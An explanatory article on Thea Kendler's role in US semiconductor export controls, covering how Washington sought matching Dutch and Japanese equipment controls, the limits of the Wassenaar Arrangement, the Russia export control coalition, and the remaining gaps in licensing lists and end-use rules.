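# Thea Kendler on coordinating semiconductor export controls with allies

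## Who is Thea Kendler, and why did US chip controls need allies?

Thea D. Rozman Kendler is an American lawyer who served under President Joe Biden as Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration. The assistant secretary writes US export controls on dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses) and licenses exports under them. Advanced computer chips became the most contested dual-use item of her term. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the best chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines used to make them. American companies build only some of those machines. Dutch and Japanese companies build others that advanced chip factories need, so the policy was unlikely to last unless their governments took part.

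The Senate confirmed Kendler on 14 December 2021 and she started work six days later, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Welcomes Bureau of Industry and Security Assistant Secretaries*. She had lived in Japan as a teenager and studied Chinese, Japanese and Russian, and from 2004 to 2014 she worked in the counsel's office of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces dual-use controls, according to her official BIS biography, *Thea Kendler*. She then spent seven years at the Justice Department prosecuting export control and espionage cases, including the case against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. The exact date she left office is less clear. Biden's term ended on 20 January 2025, and by 10 April Landon Heid was before the Senate as President Trump's nominee for the post,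 with the *Prepared Statement of Landon J. Heid* (2025). On 22 April, the law firm Mayer Brown announced her as a partner in *Former Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, Thea Kendler* (2025).

### The office

Alan Estevez ran BIS as Under Secretary in Kendler's time. The bureau's governing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives the Under Secretary two Assistant Secretaries (CM Trade Law, 2022). Kendler was the one responsible for regulation. Her staff identified technologies that might help an adversary, drafted the rules, reviewed licence applications and studied whether buyers could get the same item from a foreign supplier. Matthew Axelrod led enforcement, with agents and analysts who investigated violations and pursued penalties.

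Kendler shared licensing decisions with officials from the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, who review applications alongside BIS, and she chaired the committee that resolves their disputes. In her *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023) to the Senate Banking Committee that May, she reported that officials reviewed 5,064 applications for exports to China in 2022 and denied or returned about 26 per cent of them. Applications for China took about 90 days on average, compared with 43 for everywhere else. She cautioned that such figures understate the effect of the rules, since companies seldom apply for licences they expect to be refused.

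### How a dual-use control works

In her *Remarks of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023), a speech at Stanford University that November, she described the screening of exports as an assessment of "technical performance, destination, end user, and end use". An exporter first checks the item against the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a technical description and a classification number. The destination matters because a product that needs no licence for one country may need one for China. The end user matters because BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that face extra licence requirements, which included over 700 Chinese names by the end of 2023. An end use such as weapons work can trigger a licence requirement even for a product that is on no list. Each licence permits a particular transaction, and for some transactions BIS announces a "presumption of denial",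 which in practice amounts to a ban.

China's largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), is an example of how these tests combine. Chipmakers label generations of technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, SMIC could still buy a general-purpose American machine under the October 2022 rule for a factory making 28-nanometre chips. The same machine faced a presumption of denial for SMIC's 14-nanometre factories because the end use was different.

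Controls also differ in how many governments impose them. A unilateral control is imposed by one country without matching rules elsewhere. A multilateral control is agreed through one of four standing international regimes. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime that handles most dual-use items, operates by consensus and includes Russia. A plurilateral control is adopted in parallel by a smaller group of like-minded countries without a formal regime decision.

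Congress wrote in the 2018 Act that "export controls that are multilateral are most effective." Kendler quoted the line to the Senate in May 2023, in her *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023) to a House subcommittee that December, and in her *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2024) to the Senate Banking Committee in July 2024. Each time, she first said that unilateral controls are sometimes necessary. Although the line mentions only multilateral controls, she inferred from it a duty to coordinate with allies in general. She had already taken this broad view in her first speech in office, the *Opening Remarks by Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration Thea Kendler* (2022), when she told Massachusetts exporters that the system should be multilateral, "or plurilateral or bilateral", as much as possible. Her reason was commercial as well as strategic, since a unilateral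 control restricts American firms but not their foreign competitors.

### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on 7 October 2022. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* describes two sets of restrictions. The first covered sales to China of high-performance chips, computers containing them, and items for Chinese supercomputers. The second targeted chipmaking in China. It put advanced chipmaking equipment on the control list and required a licence for any item under BIS jurisdiction going to a factory in China whose chips met certain thresholds. These were logic chips, which do the computing, with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below; working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less; and storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more. Licence applications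 for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would judge those for foreign-owned factories in China case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help any factory that met the thresholds, even with advice.

BIS revised the rule a year later, in October 2023. Allen and Goldston (2025) recount in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had kept selling China slightly slower chips that BIS considered nearly as good for training AI models. The update added a test of "performance density" to cover such chips and lengthened the list of controlled equipment. Kendler told the House that the update changed the means but not the objective.

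She described that objective in military terms, saying in remarks reported by MeriTalk that the restrictions "aimed to impede China's ability to develop artificial intelligence systems" for advanced weapons, malicious cyber activity and intelligence work. She testified that AI can speed up military planning and logistics and improve radar and electronic warfare, and that it depends on supercomputing, which requires advanced chips. In her view, a control aimed only at the Chinese army would have been too narrow because of what Beijing calls military-civil fusion, a strategy of blurring the line between commercial firms and military programmes. If a civilian buyer may have little choice but to pass technology on, its promises about end use are less reliable, which strengthens the case for restricting the whole country.

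The Chinese government called the rules an attempt to hold back its economy. Kendler responded at Stanford that "Our goal is not to hinder China's economic development." Statements from her own department sometimes made that harder to believe. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said of the American lead in AI and chip design, "No way are we going to let them catch up." Allen and Goldston take this as a clear statement of US strategy. The two statements may be compatible, but a performance threshold blocks a hospital's order as well as a missile designer's, so the rule restricts more than Kendler's narrower account of its purpose suggests.

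### A chip made in Taiwan

Most of the restricted AI chips are made outside the United States, so BIS used the foreign direct product rule. The rule extends US licensing to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools.

Suppose a Chinese company orders AI chips from a Taiwanese foundry, a factory that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The foundry makes them with American machines, which are themselves products of American technology, so the finished chips are "direct products" under the rule. If the chips exceed the performance threshold and are going to China, the foundry must obtain a BIS licence, even though the chips have never been in the United States and no American company has to be involved in the sale. A foundry that ships without a licence risks American penalties, which it would find hard to ignore while it depends on American machines and spare parts.

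Kendler used Taiwan as her own example at Stanford, saying the rule gave Washington "unique control over this technology even without other countries joining us for now". Some cooperation still helped. CSIS noted that Taiwan had publicly promised to support enforcement, and Kendler told senators that her bureau worked closely with manufacturing countries so that their officials and firms understood the rules.

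For chipmaking equipment, Kendler pointed to the national regulations of other producing countries and did not claim the same unique control. Applying the foreign direct product rule to allied firms' machines was far more divisive, and in 2022 and 2023 Washington sought the consent of those firms' governments.

### Why equipment was the pressure point

A factory builds a chip in layers, repeating much the same cycle for each. A deposition machine lays a thin film on a silicon wafer. Another machine coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography scanner projects a circuit pattern onto the resist, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. Process control machines measure the result and look for defects.

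American firms, chiefly Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are strongest in deposition, etching and process control. CSIS counted 11 types of advanced machine in the October 2022 rule that had no foreign substitute. But Dutch and Japanese companies held more than 99 per cent of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the most advanced chips require, and the Dutch government had kept those out of China since 2019. ASML and Japan's Nikon supply the immersion lithography machines one generation below. Japanese firms also dominate the market for machines that apply and develop resist. Tokyo Electron specialises in these machines and also competes with the American firms in etching and deposition. Japan had 26 per cent of the whole equipment market in 2022, second only to the United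 States, according to Domino Theory.

China had little to replace them with. Kendler told the Senate that the country's only maker of lithography machines, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, had made no major advance beyond 90-nanometre equipment.

This division of labour left Washington with two gaps. The obvious one was lithography, since China could still buy machines that no American company sold. The other was backfill, in which a foreign supplier replaces the sales that a control has stopped. Before October 2022, Dutch and Japanese firms had little reason to spend billions developing rivals to American etching or deposition machines. With the Americans shut out of the Chinese market, they might have had one. CSIS judged that China would need decades to replace the lost American equipment alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Nobody can test those estimates,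 and the shorter one looks optimistic for machines this complex. But the incentive was real enough, and Kendler also worried about backfill. She compared unilateral controls to "damming half the river", a phrase she borrowed from Eric Hirschhorn, a former Under Secretary.

The United States went first because Chinese firms were stockpiling equipment and because Washington wanted to show allies that it would bear the costs it was about to ask of them, CSIS explains. But one US official told Reuters, in a remark Allen and Goldston quote, that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

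### Who negotiated with The Hague and Tokyo

Press reports and official notices show people other than Kendler leading these talks. The officials due to travel to the Netherlands in November 2022 were Estevez and Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council, according to Taipei Times (2022). The next month Raimondo telephoned Japan's industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, with what Nordot described as probably the first request at ministerial level. *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023) reported that Biden himself pressed the Dutch and Japanese prime ministers in January 2023. Negotiators from both countries then came to Washington for discussions "being led by the national security adviser", Jake Sullivan, according to a White House spokesman quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Japanese and Dutch officials in US to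 discuss chips*. Those talks produced the understanding on equipment. A month later, Estevez was the Commerce witness when the House Foreign Affairs Committee sought to hear about work with the Dutch and Japanese, as the record of *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression* (2023) shows. Fortune (2024) reported that he was also due in the Netherlands in April 2024, while Washington was urging the Dutch to stop firms servicing machines already in China.

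Kendler's documented diplomacy concerned other matters. In a profile for its *Women's History Month* series, the U.S. Department of Commerce presented her as the woman behind the export controls on Russia. She also worked directly with Japan. On 22 February 2024 she represented the United States in Tokyo at the first meeting of American, Japanese and South Korean export control chiefs, according to Japan's industry ministry, METI (2024). The three agreed to align further on Russia and to cooperate on controls for emerging technologies. Neither METI nor BIS, in its *Readout On The Trilateral United States-Japan-Republic Of Korea Convening* (2024), mentioned chipmaking equipment.

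She may have done more in private. Her office was responsible for the rule the allies were being asked to match, so her staff probably contributed something to the negotiating position. C.S. Eliot Kang, a State Department official who testified beside her in January 2024, said some export control diplomacy stays within confidential exchanges, according to the transcript of *Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific* (2024). Still, no public source shows her leading the talks with either government on equipment.

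Her public remarks rarely name the Netherlands. Her Senate statement of May 2023, four months after the Washington talks, does not mention the country. At Stanford she spoke at length about Japan as a partner, but on chipmaking equipment she said only that "other countries" producing the most advanced machines had adopted similar controls. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls* (2023) suggests that she probably meant the Netherlands and Japan.

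## Why did she think Wassenaar was not enough, and what did she want added?

In January 2024, Kendler told the House that no multilateral regime had yet reached consensus on the American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. She wanted to keep the Wassenaar Arrangement, which would normally have listed such items, and add smaller coalitions that could adopt controls when Wassenaar could not. The group that restricted exports to Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was already a working example.

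### How an item gets onto the Wassenaar list

Wassenaar replaced a Cold War body called CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. According to *Export Controls—International Coordination*, Casey's 2023 report for Congress, CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994 and joined with other countries, including Russia, to found Wassenaar in 1996. The new organisation had no common adversary. Its members, now 42, try to prevent build-ups of weapons and dual-use items that could destabilise any region. *The multilateral export control regimes*, a study by Brockmann and Héau for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes this as a move away from using controls against a particular group of states.

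A new entry on the list begins as a proposal from one government. BIS drafts the American proposals with advice from five technical committees that include industry members. A proposal can tighten a control, relax it, or remove an item that has become widely available. According to Kendler's testimony, technical experts from the member states meet three times a year to debate the proposals and settle what each would cover. The members then decide by consensus, so one government can stop a change that the other 41 want. If nobody objects, each government still has to write the change into its own law because, as Brockmann and Héau explain, the lists are politically but not legally binding.

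That last step can be slow too, and the United States caused some of the delay itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) took effect fourteen months after the meeting that made those decisions, although the bureau had added four of the technologies to the American list in August 2022. Its *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) took ten months.

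Even if Russia had agreed to add advanced chipmaking machines to the Wassenaar list, the United States would have got less than it wanted. A listing commits a government to require a licence for the item, but not to refuse the licence when the buyer is Chinese. The Dutch and Japanese governments would still have decided whether to approve sales to China.

### Kendler's case for something more

In her Stanford speech of November 2023, Kendler complained that the regimes could be slow and that the need for unanimity complicated them. She also blamed Russia, saying it had "hampered the updating of controls on emerging technologies" at Wassenaar. She was blunter on 28 March 2024, when she told her bureau's annual Update conference for exporters that Russia had "stood in the way of new multilateral controls" at Wassenaar for two years (Kendler, 2024).

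Delay and obstruction mattered so much because of other countries' laws. The United States can control an item on its own authority, but Kendler explained at Stanford that many of its partners have laws that provide only for controls the regimes have agreed on, and that some have long barred any others. In such a country, a Russian objection could stop the government from restricting its own companies even if it agreed with Washington about the danger. She did not name the countries. The obstacle was evidently not absolute everywhere, since the Dutch and Japanese governments found ways to impose their equipment rules nationally.

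The same legal dependence was central to Kendler's defence of the regimes. She told the House that without them, many allies would not have the export control powers they have today. American engineers still went to the technical meetings, and BIS still contributed to Wassenaar's guidance on good practice. She said unanimity could "both help or hinder U.S. objectives". She did not elaborate, but one obvious benefit is that it gives Washington a veto too.

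Her answers at the hearing were more relaxed than her speeches. Representative Ann Wagner asked where the biggest gaps in protecting critical technologies were, and Kendler said there were no big ones, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee transcript. If the controls missed a new technology, she said, her bureau was working on it with allies, particularly members of Wassenaar. This is hard to reconcile with her statement ten weeks later about two years of Russian obstruction, unless she meant her bureau was working with Wassenaar's members outside its formal process.

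### How much was Russia blocking?

Kendler told the House that 31 American proposals to Wassenaar had succeeded "in the last three years" and become published rules. This seems at first to undermine her complaint, since a completely deadlocked organisation would not have accepted about ten proposals a year from one member.

But the figure doesn't settle the question, because it covers three years and Kendler gave no annual breakdown. Members had probably agreed to some of the 31 before the invasion, since BIS published the results of the December 2021 meeting during that period. The agreements from late 2023 were probably too recent to have become American rules by the time she testified. Her description of the proposals also mixes new entries with deletions, changes to technical parameters and editorial corrections, so the total is poor evidence that members could agree to control a quantum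 computer.

The December 2022 decisions are more useful because they came after the invasion. Members agreed that month to change both the dual-use and munitions lists, so Russia had not stopped all work. Reviewing 2023, SIPRI found that the three regimes with Russia as a member had difficulty agreeing on new list categories, chairs and public statements, but could still make incremental updates.

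Kendler's claim holds if "new multilateral controls" means controls on kinds of technology that the list did not already cover, but it is too strong as a description of Wassenaar as a whole. Even the narrower problem mattered to her, because she most wanted to control new kinds of technology.

### The coalition against Russia

Wassenaar would not act against one of its own members, so in early 2022 the United States built what became the Global Export Control Coalition. Kendler travelled with Treasury officials to London, Brussels, Paris and Berlin to assemble it. Her deputy, Matt Borman, spent the following week in Brussels, and both spoke to foreign counterparts every day. They could build on an export control working group that American and European officials had set up the previous autumn. By the end of March, 33 countries had joined the United States, and the number of partners later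 reached 38.

Kendler (2022), in *Keynote Remarks of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, used trade figures to explain why coordinating with allies was worth the effort. About 5 per cent of Russia's imports came from the United States. A complete American embargo would have left the other 95 per cent untouched, and foreign companies could have replaced much of what was lost. Together, the United States, the European Union (EU) and the other partners supplied roughly 50 per cent.

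These shares cover all imports, including goods with no military use, so they measure the coalition's potential leverage, not the trade it stopped. Kendler quoted President Biden's estimate that the allies would cut off more than half of Russia's high-tech imports. The other half of Russia's trade remained a weakness, and by 2024 she was telling the House that Russia was turning increasingly to Chinese suppliers.

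The partners aligned their policies and applied them through their own laws. They agreed to deny Russia items on the regimes' lists and restricted 52 categories that the United States had controlled alone. Later, the coalition published a list of 45 customs codes for microelectronics and other goods that Russia and Iran sought for missiles and drones. Many of these goods were too ordinary to appear on a traditional control list. Kendler took the list to separate meetings with 14 governments in Kuala Lumpur in the autumn of 2023.

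The United States also extended its foreign direct product rule to Russia and Belarus, but exempted countries whose own controls were substantially similar. For example, a German company that uses American machines to make an electronic component deals only with the German authorities if it wants to sell that component to Russia. Without the exemption, it might also need American permission.

Kendler argued that these countries did not need a second layer of American control. She also had a commercial reason for exempting them, because companies at a joint American and European event in October 2021 had complained that the reach of US rules discouraged European firms from working with American ones. The exemption addressed that complaint and gave governments a reason to adopt similar controls. Where a country was unlikely to do so, she said, her staff were helping its government and industries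 understand how the American rule would apply to them.

### Would the same approach work on China?

At the January 2024 House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, Representative Andy Kim asked which parts of the progress on Russia might transfer to China. Kendler pointed to the relationships among officials who ran export controls in 39 economies. They now knew each other and could discuss emerging technologies on a practical level, which she said "can certainly carry over into any other space". This was a modest claim, since officials can discuss technologies without agreeing to impose the same restrictions.

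Kim then asked Kang, the State Department witness, about Indo-Pacific countries with less experience of export controls. Kang agreed that the cooperation could transfer, but he saw two obstacles. Some countries in the region lacked basic strategic trade laws, and China was the largest trading partner for many of them, so it was unclear how much political will they had to cooperate. In response, the State Department was appealing to national leaders and paying to build up local agencies, particularly in Southeast Asia, where companies package finished chips.

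Kang's point about trade also applies to the Netherlands and Japan, because their companies sell to China too. He was not talking about those two countries, which have long-established control systems. *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a broader version of Kang's point, warning that allied governments' different strategies towards China could undermine controls aimed at a single country.

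The invasion had also given the partners a motive that they lacked in China's case. In 2022 Kendler said that they were "responding to a shared horror with common purpose". In 2024 she said that American intelligence had helped to focus them on the threat, and that sharing more of it could win support for technology controls as well. Intelligence may persuade a government that a sale is dangerous, but it does not replace the revenue from that sale.

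China is the easier case in one respect, because a coalition to control chipmaking equipment can be very small. Only a few countries make the most advanced machines, whereas the United States needed 33 partners to cover roughly half of Russia's imports. But a small coalition also makes each government's agreement much more important, since one holdout can do more damage.

### The International Policy Office and the September 2024 rule

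In her March 2024 speech, Kendler announced an International Policy Office within Export Administration. Its job was to lead work with individual countries and small groups of them, and to make the relationships of the previous two years permanent. It could also study a country's plans without tying the work to one technology or regime. Her staff had already travelled widely for this purpose, visiting The Hague, Tokyo, Seoul, Brussels and elsewhere in 2023.

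In the same speech she promised new plurilateral controls based on discussions at Wassenaar in 2022 and 2023. She called these "workarounds" and credited State Department colleagues and foreign partners with much of the effort. The clearest result came on 6 September 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) introduced controls on several semiconductor, quantum and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) items. The bureau explained that the relevant multilateral regime did not yet cover these items and that several partners had already adopted consistent controls on them.

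The rule also rewarded countries that took part. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) created a licence exception for exports to, and re-exports by, countries that had adopted matching controls. An American company could therefore sell a newly controlled quantum item to an eligible country without applying for an individual licence. The Russia coalition had a similar incentive, as governments that policed their own exports also faced less American licensing.

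The rule did not replace Wassenaar. The 2018 Act still requires the United States to try to add technologies like these to the appropriate regime's list. The plurilateral control let Washington and its partners act first, which is close to what Kendler had been arguing for.

European governments were moving in a similar direction. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (May 2024) reported that ministers wanted a way to adopt controls that the regimes had not formally accepted. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's trade commissioner, welcomed the idea of adding to EU law the controls that Russia had blocked. The idea addressed the legal problem Kendler had described at Stanford, which only European legislators could fix.

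### A new regime or a looser arrangement?

The American experts Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein wanted to go further. In May 2022 they proposed a fifth regime of technologically advanced democracies to work alongside the existing four. Its members would give themselves the legal power to control items outside the existing regimes' lists and to target particular countries. In exchange, the United States would exempt their exports from most of its rules that reach into foreign countries. Wolf and Weinstein worried that cooperation against Russia would fade unless governments built it into their laws and institutions.

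Kendler used a similar incentive but preferred a looser structure. At Stanford, she spoke of working through the existing regimes while building "new plurilateral and bilateral engagements". Her approach was quicker to set up, and a government could accept one control without joining a whole programme. But it depended heavily on who held office. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Western arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated in 2025 because American policy changed. Arms embargoes are separate from dual-use controls, but Wolf and Weinstein had worried about this kind of drift.

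CNAS supported a new regime but expected it to take time, and suggested that allies use Wassenaar's experts group to coordinate plurilateral controls in the meantime. It feared that a long series of improvised controls would fragment supply chains. Brunel (2024) called for a treaty in *Adopt a treaty for semiconductor export control*. Officials also discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia, according to WorldECR (2024). Expelling Russia would be difficult because Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

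The best argument for keeping Wassenaar is its reach. SIPRI notes that a growing number of countries outside Wassenaar and the other export control regimes apply the regimes' controls in their own laws. A group of American allies might struggle to persuade as many countries to adopt its controls. Brockmann and Héau record that China and several developing countries already accuse the existing regimes of restricting peaceful trade, and that accusation would be easier to make against a group that chose its members for their politics.

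### Wassenaar and its alternatives in late 2026

Wassenaar still works, within limits. Its members met in Vienna in December 2025, where they revised entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and other items, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) gives no examples involving advanced chips or quantum computers. Russia remains a member, and the next annual meeting is due this month.

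The practice Kendler called a workaround has since become common. Russia vetoed several additions to the Wassenaar list, and SIPRI found that a growing number of states and the EU had responded by adopting controls on items their officials had discussed there. The EU's 2025 update to its controls was its first without international consensus since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, which cites the Financial Times.

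The EU updated its list again in September 2026, adding some advanced computing chips, equipment for cleaning single wafers, and equipment for developing and inspecting the masks that carry circuit patterns in extreme ultraviolet lithography. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the update combined the regimes' 2025 decisions with further commitments that EU countries had accepted within Wassenaar. The wording suggests that governments still use Wassenaar to work out common controls, even when the full membership cannot adopt them.

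The newest American chip rule relies more on pressure than Kendler's September 2024 rule, which offered governments easier trade if they adopted matching controls. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau saw a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion of the American controls may face import restrictions or a lower status in the American control system.

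## How far did Dutch and Japanese equipment controls match the American ones?

By September 2023, the Netherlands and Japan both required licences for many of the advanced machines that the United States had restricted eleven months earlier. Kendler called their controls "similar" and later "comparable", which was reasonable for the lists of machines, although gaps remained. But the American rules were much stricter about which factories could buy equipment, who could repair it and when officials should refuse a licence.

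### From a private understanding to published rules

The Washington talks of January 2023 produced no public text. Some officials told CSIS that the result was an "understanding" rather than a formal deal, because details were still open. CSIS's sources confirmed that the Dutch and Japanese would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines to China and prevent their companies from replacing the American equipment that China could no longer buy. All three governments kept quiet about the other terms, probably to give China less reason to retaliate.

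CSIS used the American rule to try to work out the missing terms. It grouped lithography machines into five generations. The Dutch already withheld the newest, extreme ultraviolet machines, and the oldest, from the 1980s, were useless for advanced chips. The three generations in between were deep ultraviolet machines. CSIS concluded that the governments had probably agreed to restrict the best of these, immersion machines, which print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer.

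The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament on 8 March 2023 that new controls were coming. Japan issued its final ordinance on 23 May, and it took effect on 23 July. The ordinance added 23 kinds of equipment to the Japanese control list: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. The Dutch government published its regulation on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September.

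The Dutch list was shorter, covering the better immersion machines, certain deposition machines, and the pellicles (thin protective films) used in extreme ultraviolet lithography. The regulation identifies machines by the technology they use or by a performance threshold, according to CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Related Government Documents*.

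### Why neither country named China

The Dutch acted under Article 9 of the European Union's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state use public security or human rights grounds to control items that are not on the common EU list. The Dutch regulation requires a licence for exports to any country outside the EU. Japan used an ordinance under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, and also required licences for all destinations. It then made general licences available for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. China was not among them, so a Japanese company needs permission for each export of a listed machine there.

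Both governments could therefore treat China differently without naming it in their rules. Schreinemacher called the Dutch measure country-neutral, and Japan's industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that he had no specific country in mind. Most people in the industry probably still understood that the rules were aimed at China.

The neutral wording offered only limited protection against retaliation. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their regulation, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Kendler said in her House testimony that December, *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part II* (2023), that China had not substantiated its security rationale and that she suspected retaliation for earlier semiconductor controls.

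The American rules identify their targets openly. The 2023 update extended the equipment controls from China to 22 other countries under US arms embargoes.

### From a condition to "comparable"

Kendler first used the word "comparable" for what allies needed to do. In *Countering China*, her Senate testimony of 31 May 2023, she said that controls "can only be effective when other technology producers implement comparable controls." She did not say whether any had done so. Japan's ordinance was eight days old and not yet in force, and the Dutch had not published theirs.

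When Kendler testified to the House on 12 December, the Dutch and Japanese rules had been in force for months, yet she repeated the same sentence and again named neither country. She was probably reusing prepared text, because she had already given a more positive account at Stanford in November. In *Geopolitics of Technology in East Asia* (2023), she said other producers of the most advanced equipment had "adopted similar controls under their national regulations".

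In January 2024 Kendler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that these countries had adopted similar controls "independently". This was legally accurate, since each government had used its own powers, but she left out the months of American requests that preceded the rules. She may have chosen the word as a courtesy to governments that did not want to appear to be taking orders from Washington.

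Kendler finally named the two countries on 25 July 2024, when Senator Chris Van Hollen suggested that work with ASML and Tokyo Electron had progressed less than expected and asked when Washington might apply the foreign direct product rule. According to the transcript in the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026), she replied that the Dutch and Japanese had imposed independent controls on chipmaking tools and said, "They are comparable to ours."

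The rest of her sentence is garbled in the transcript, but it refers to what the United States "picked up last October in our amended controls". She may have meant only that the American equipment list of October 2023 resembled the allied lists. That claim would be much easier to defend than one about the whole system.

Peter Harrell, a former White House official, testified to a congressional commission on China in May 2024 that the Dutch and Japanese controls were "broadly similar" to the American ones. Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla called American and allied controls "misaligned" in an August letter to Estevez, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Harrell was judging whether the allies had joined the policy at all, while Lofgren and Padilla were asking whether companies in the three countries faced the same restrictions.

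### Her working channel with Japan

Kendler was in regular contact with Japanese officials, partly through the Japan-U.S. Commercial and Industrial Partnership. The partnership's ministers issued a joint statement in May 2023, the same month that Japan published its equipment ordinance. By Kendler's account to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the export control work described in the statement chiefly concerned Russia. The two governments would align their Russia controls, act against evasion and backfill, and help countries in Southeast Asia and elsewhere build up their own export control systems. They also promised to carry out recommendations from companies and other interested parties.

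Kendler mentions neither chipmaking equipment nor China in her account of the statement. At Stanford, she said that the partnership with Japan ran "quite a bit deeper than just these activities", so the published aims probably understate what officials discussed. She also described practical cooperation in Kuala Lumpur, where her Japanese counterpart presented the Russia coalition's list of customs codes in his keynote speech. In January 2024 she told the U.S. House of Representatives that Japan and South Korea had been main partners in the Russia effort. Her remarks are evidence that the United States and Japan worked well together, but not that this channel produced the equipment rules.

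Kendler also praised Japan for leading the Group of Seven (G7) to a statement on export controls at Hiroshima in May 2023. The leaders affirmed that it was important to cooperate on technologies such as microelectronics. She called this a "seminal moment", although the passage she quoted did not commit anyone to control a particular machine.

### Which machines needed a licence?

The equipment lists were the closest match, and even Lofgren and Padilla acknowledged that BIS was working to align them. The most important difference concerned older immersion machines and depended on a measurement called overlay.

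A factory without extreme ultraviolet machines can still print very fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times. Each exposure has to line up almost exactly with the one before, and the alignment error is called overlay. The Dutch regulation of 2023 covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. The American update that October covered those with an overlay of up to 2.40 nanometres if they were going to advanced Chinese factories.

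In October 2023, ASML needed no Dutch licence to sell such a factory a machine with an overlay of 1.6 nanometres. From mid-November, the United States required an American licence if the machine contained any American parts. On 7 September 2024, the Dutch extended their own licensing to these older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and ASML could apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one.

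This gap was still open when Kendler told Van Hollen that the controls were comparable. It was serious because the threshold left out older models that could help with advanced production. SMIC had already used deep ultraviolet machines to make a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone.

The lists became more alike after that. In 2024 Japan added electron microscopes for imaging chips and technology for a newer transistor design. The Dutch added measuring and inspection equipment from April 2025. The EU's 2025 update added lithography, deposition and etching equipment, so other member states now control machines that only the Dutch had listed before. The September 2026 update added equipment for cleaning single wafers, more than three years after Japan listed certain cleaning machines.

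The American rules also kept changing, which made them harder for allies to match. In December 2024, the United States added 140 companies to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, according to CSIS (2025).

### Which factories could buy them?

Under the October 2022 rule, SMIC's older factories could buy general-purpose American machines that its advanced factories could not. CSIS calls these machines "node-agnostic" because factories use them to make both old and new generations of chips.

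The Dutch and Japanese rules depend mainly on which machine is being sold. If an etching machine is not on Japan's list, its maker can generally sell it to an advanced Chinese factory that an American competitor cannot supply. Lofgren and Padilla wrote that the United States imposed end-use restrictions that its allies did not, and that no other country had a list like the Entity List. Japan publishes a list of foreign organisations, some of them Chinese, that it suspects of links to weapons of mass destruction, but that list has a narrower purpose and does not cut off chip factories as the American one can.

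Lofgren and Padilla wrote that only the United States had applied controls to memory chips and the equipment to make them. In late 2022 the American company Lam Research had to abandon its machines at a factory owned by Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese maker of storage memory. Lam had been the only supplier of certain etching machines for such chips. Japan's Tokyo Electron was working in the same factory and, according to the letter, quickly developed a replacement.

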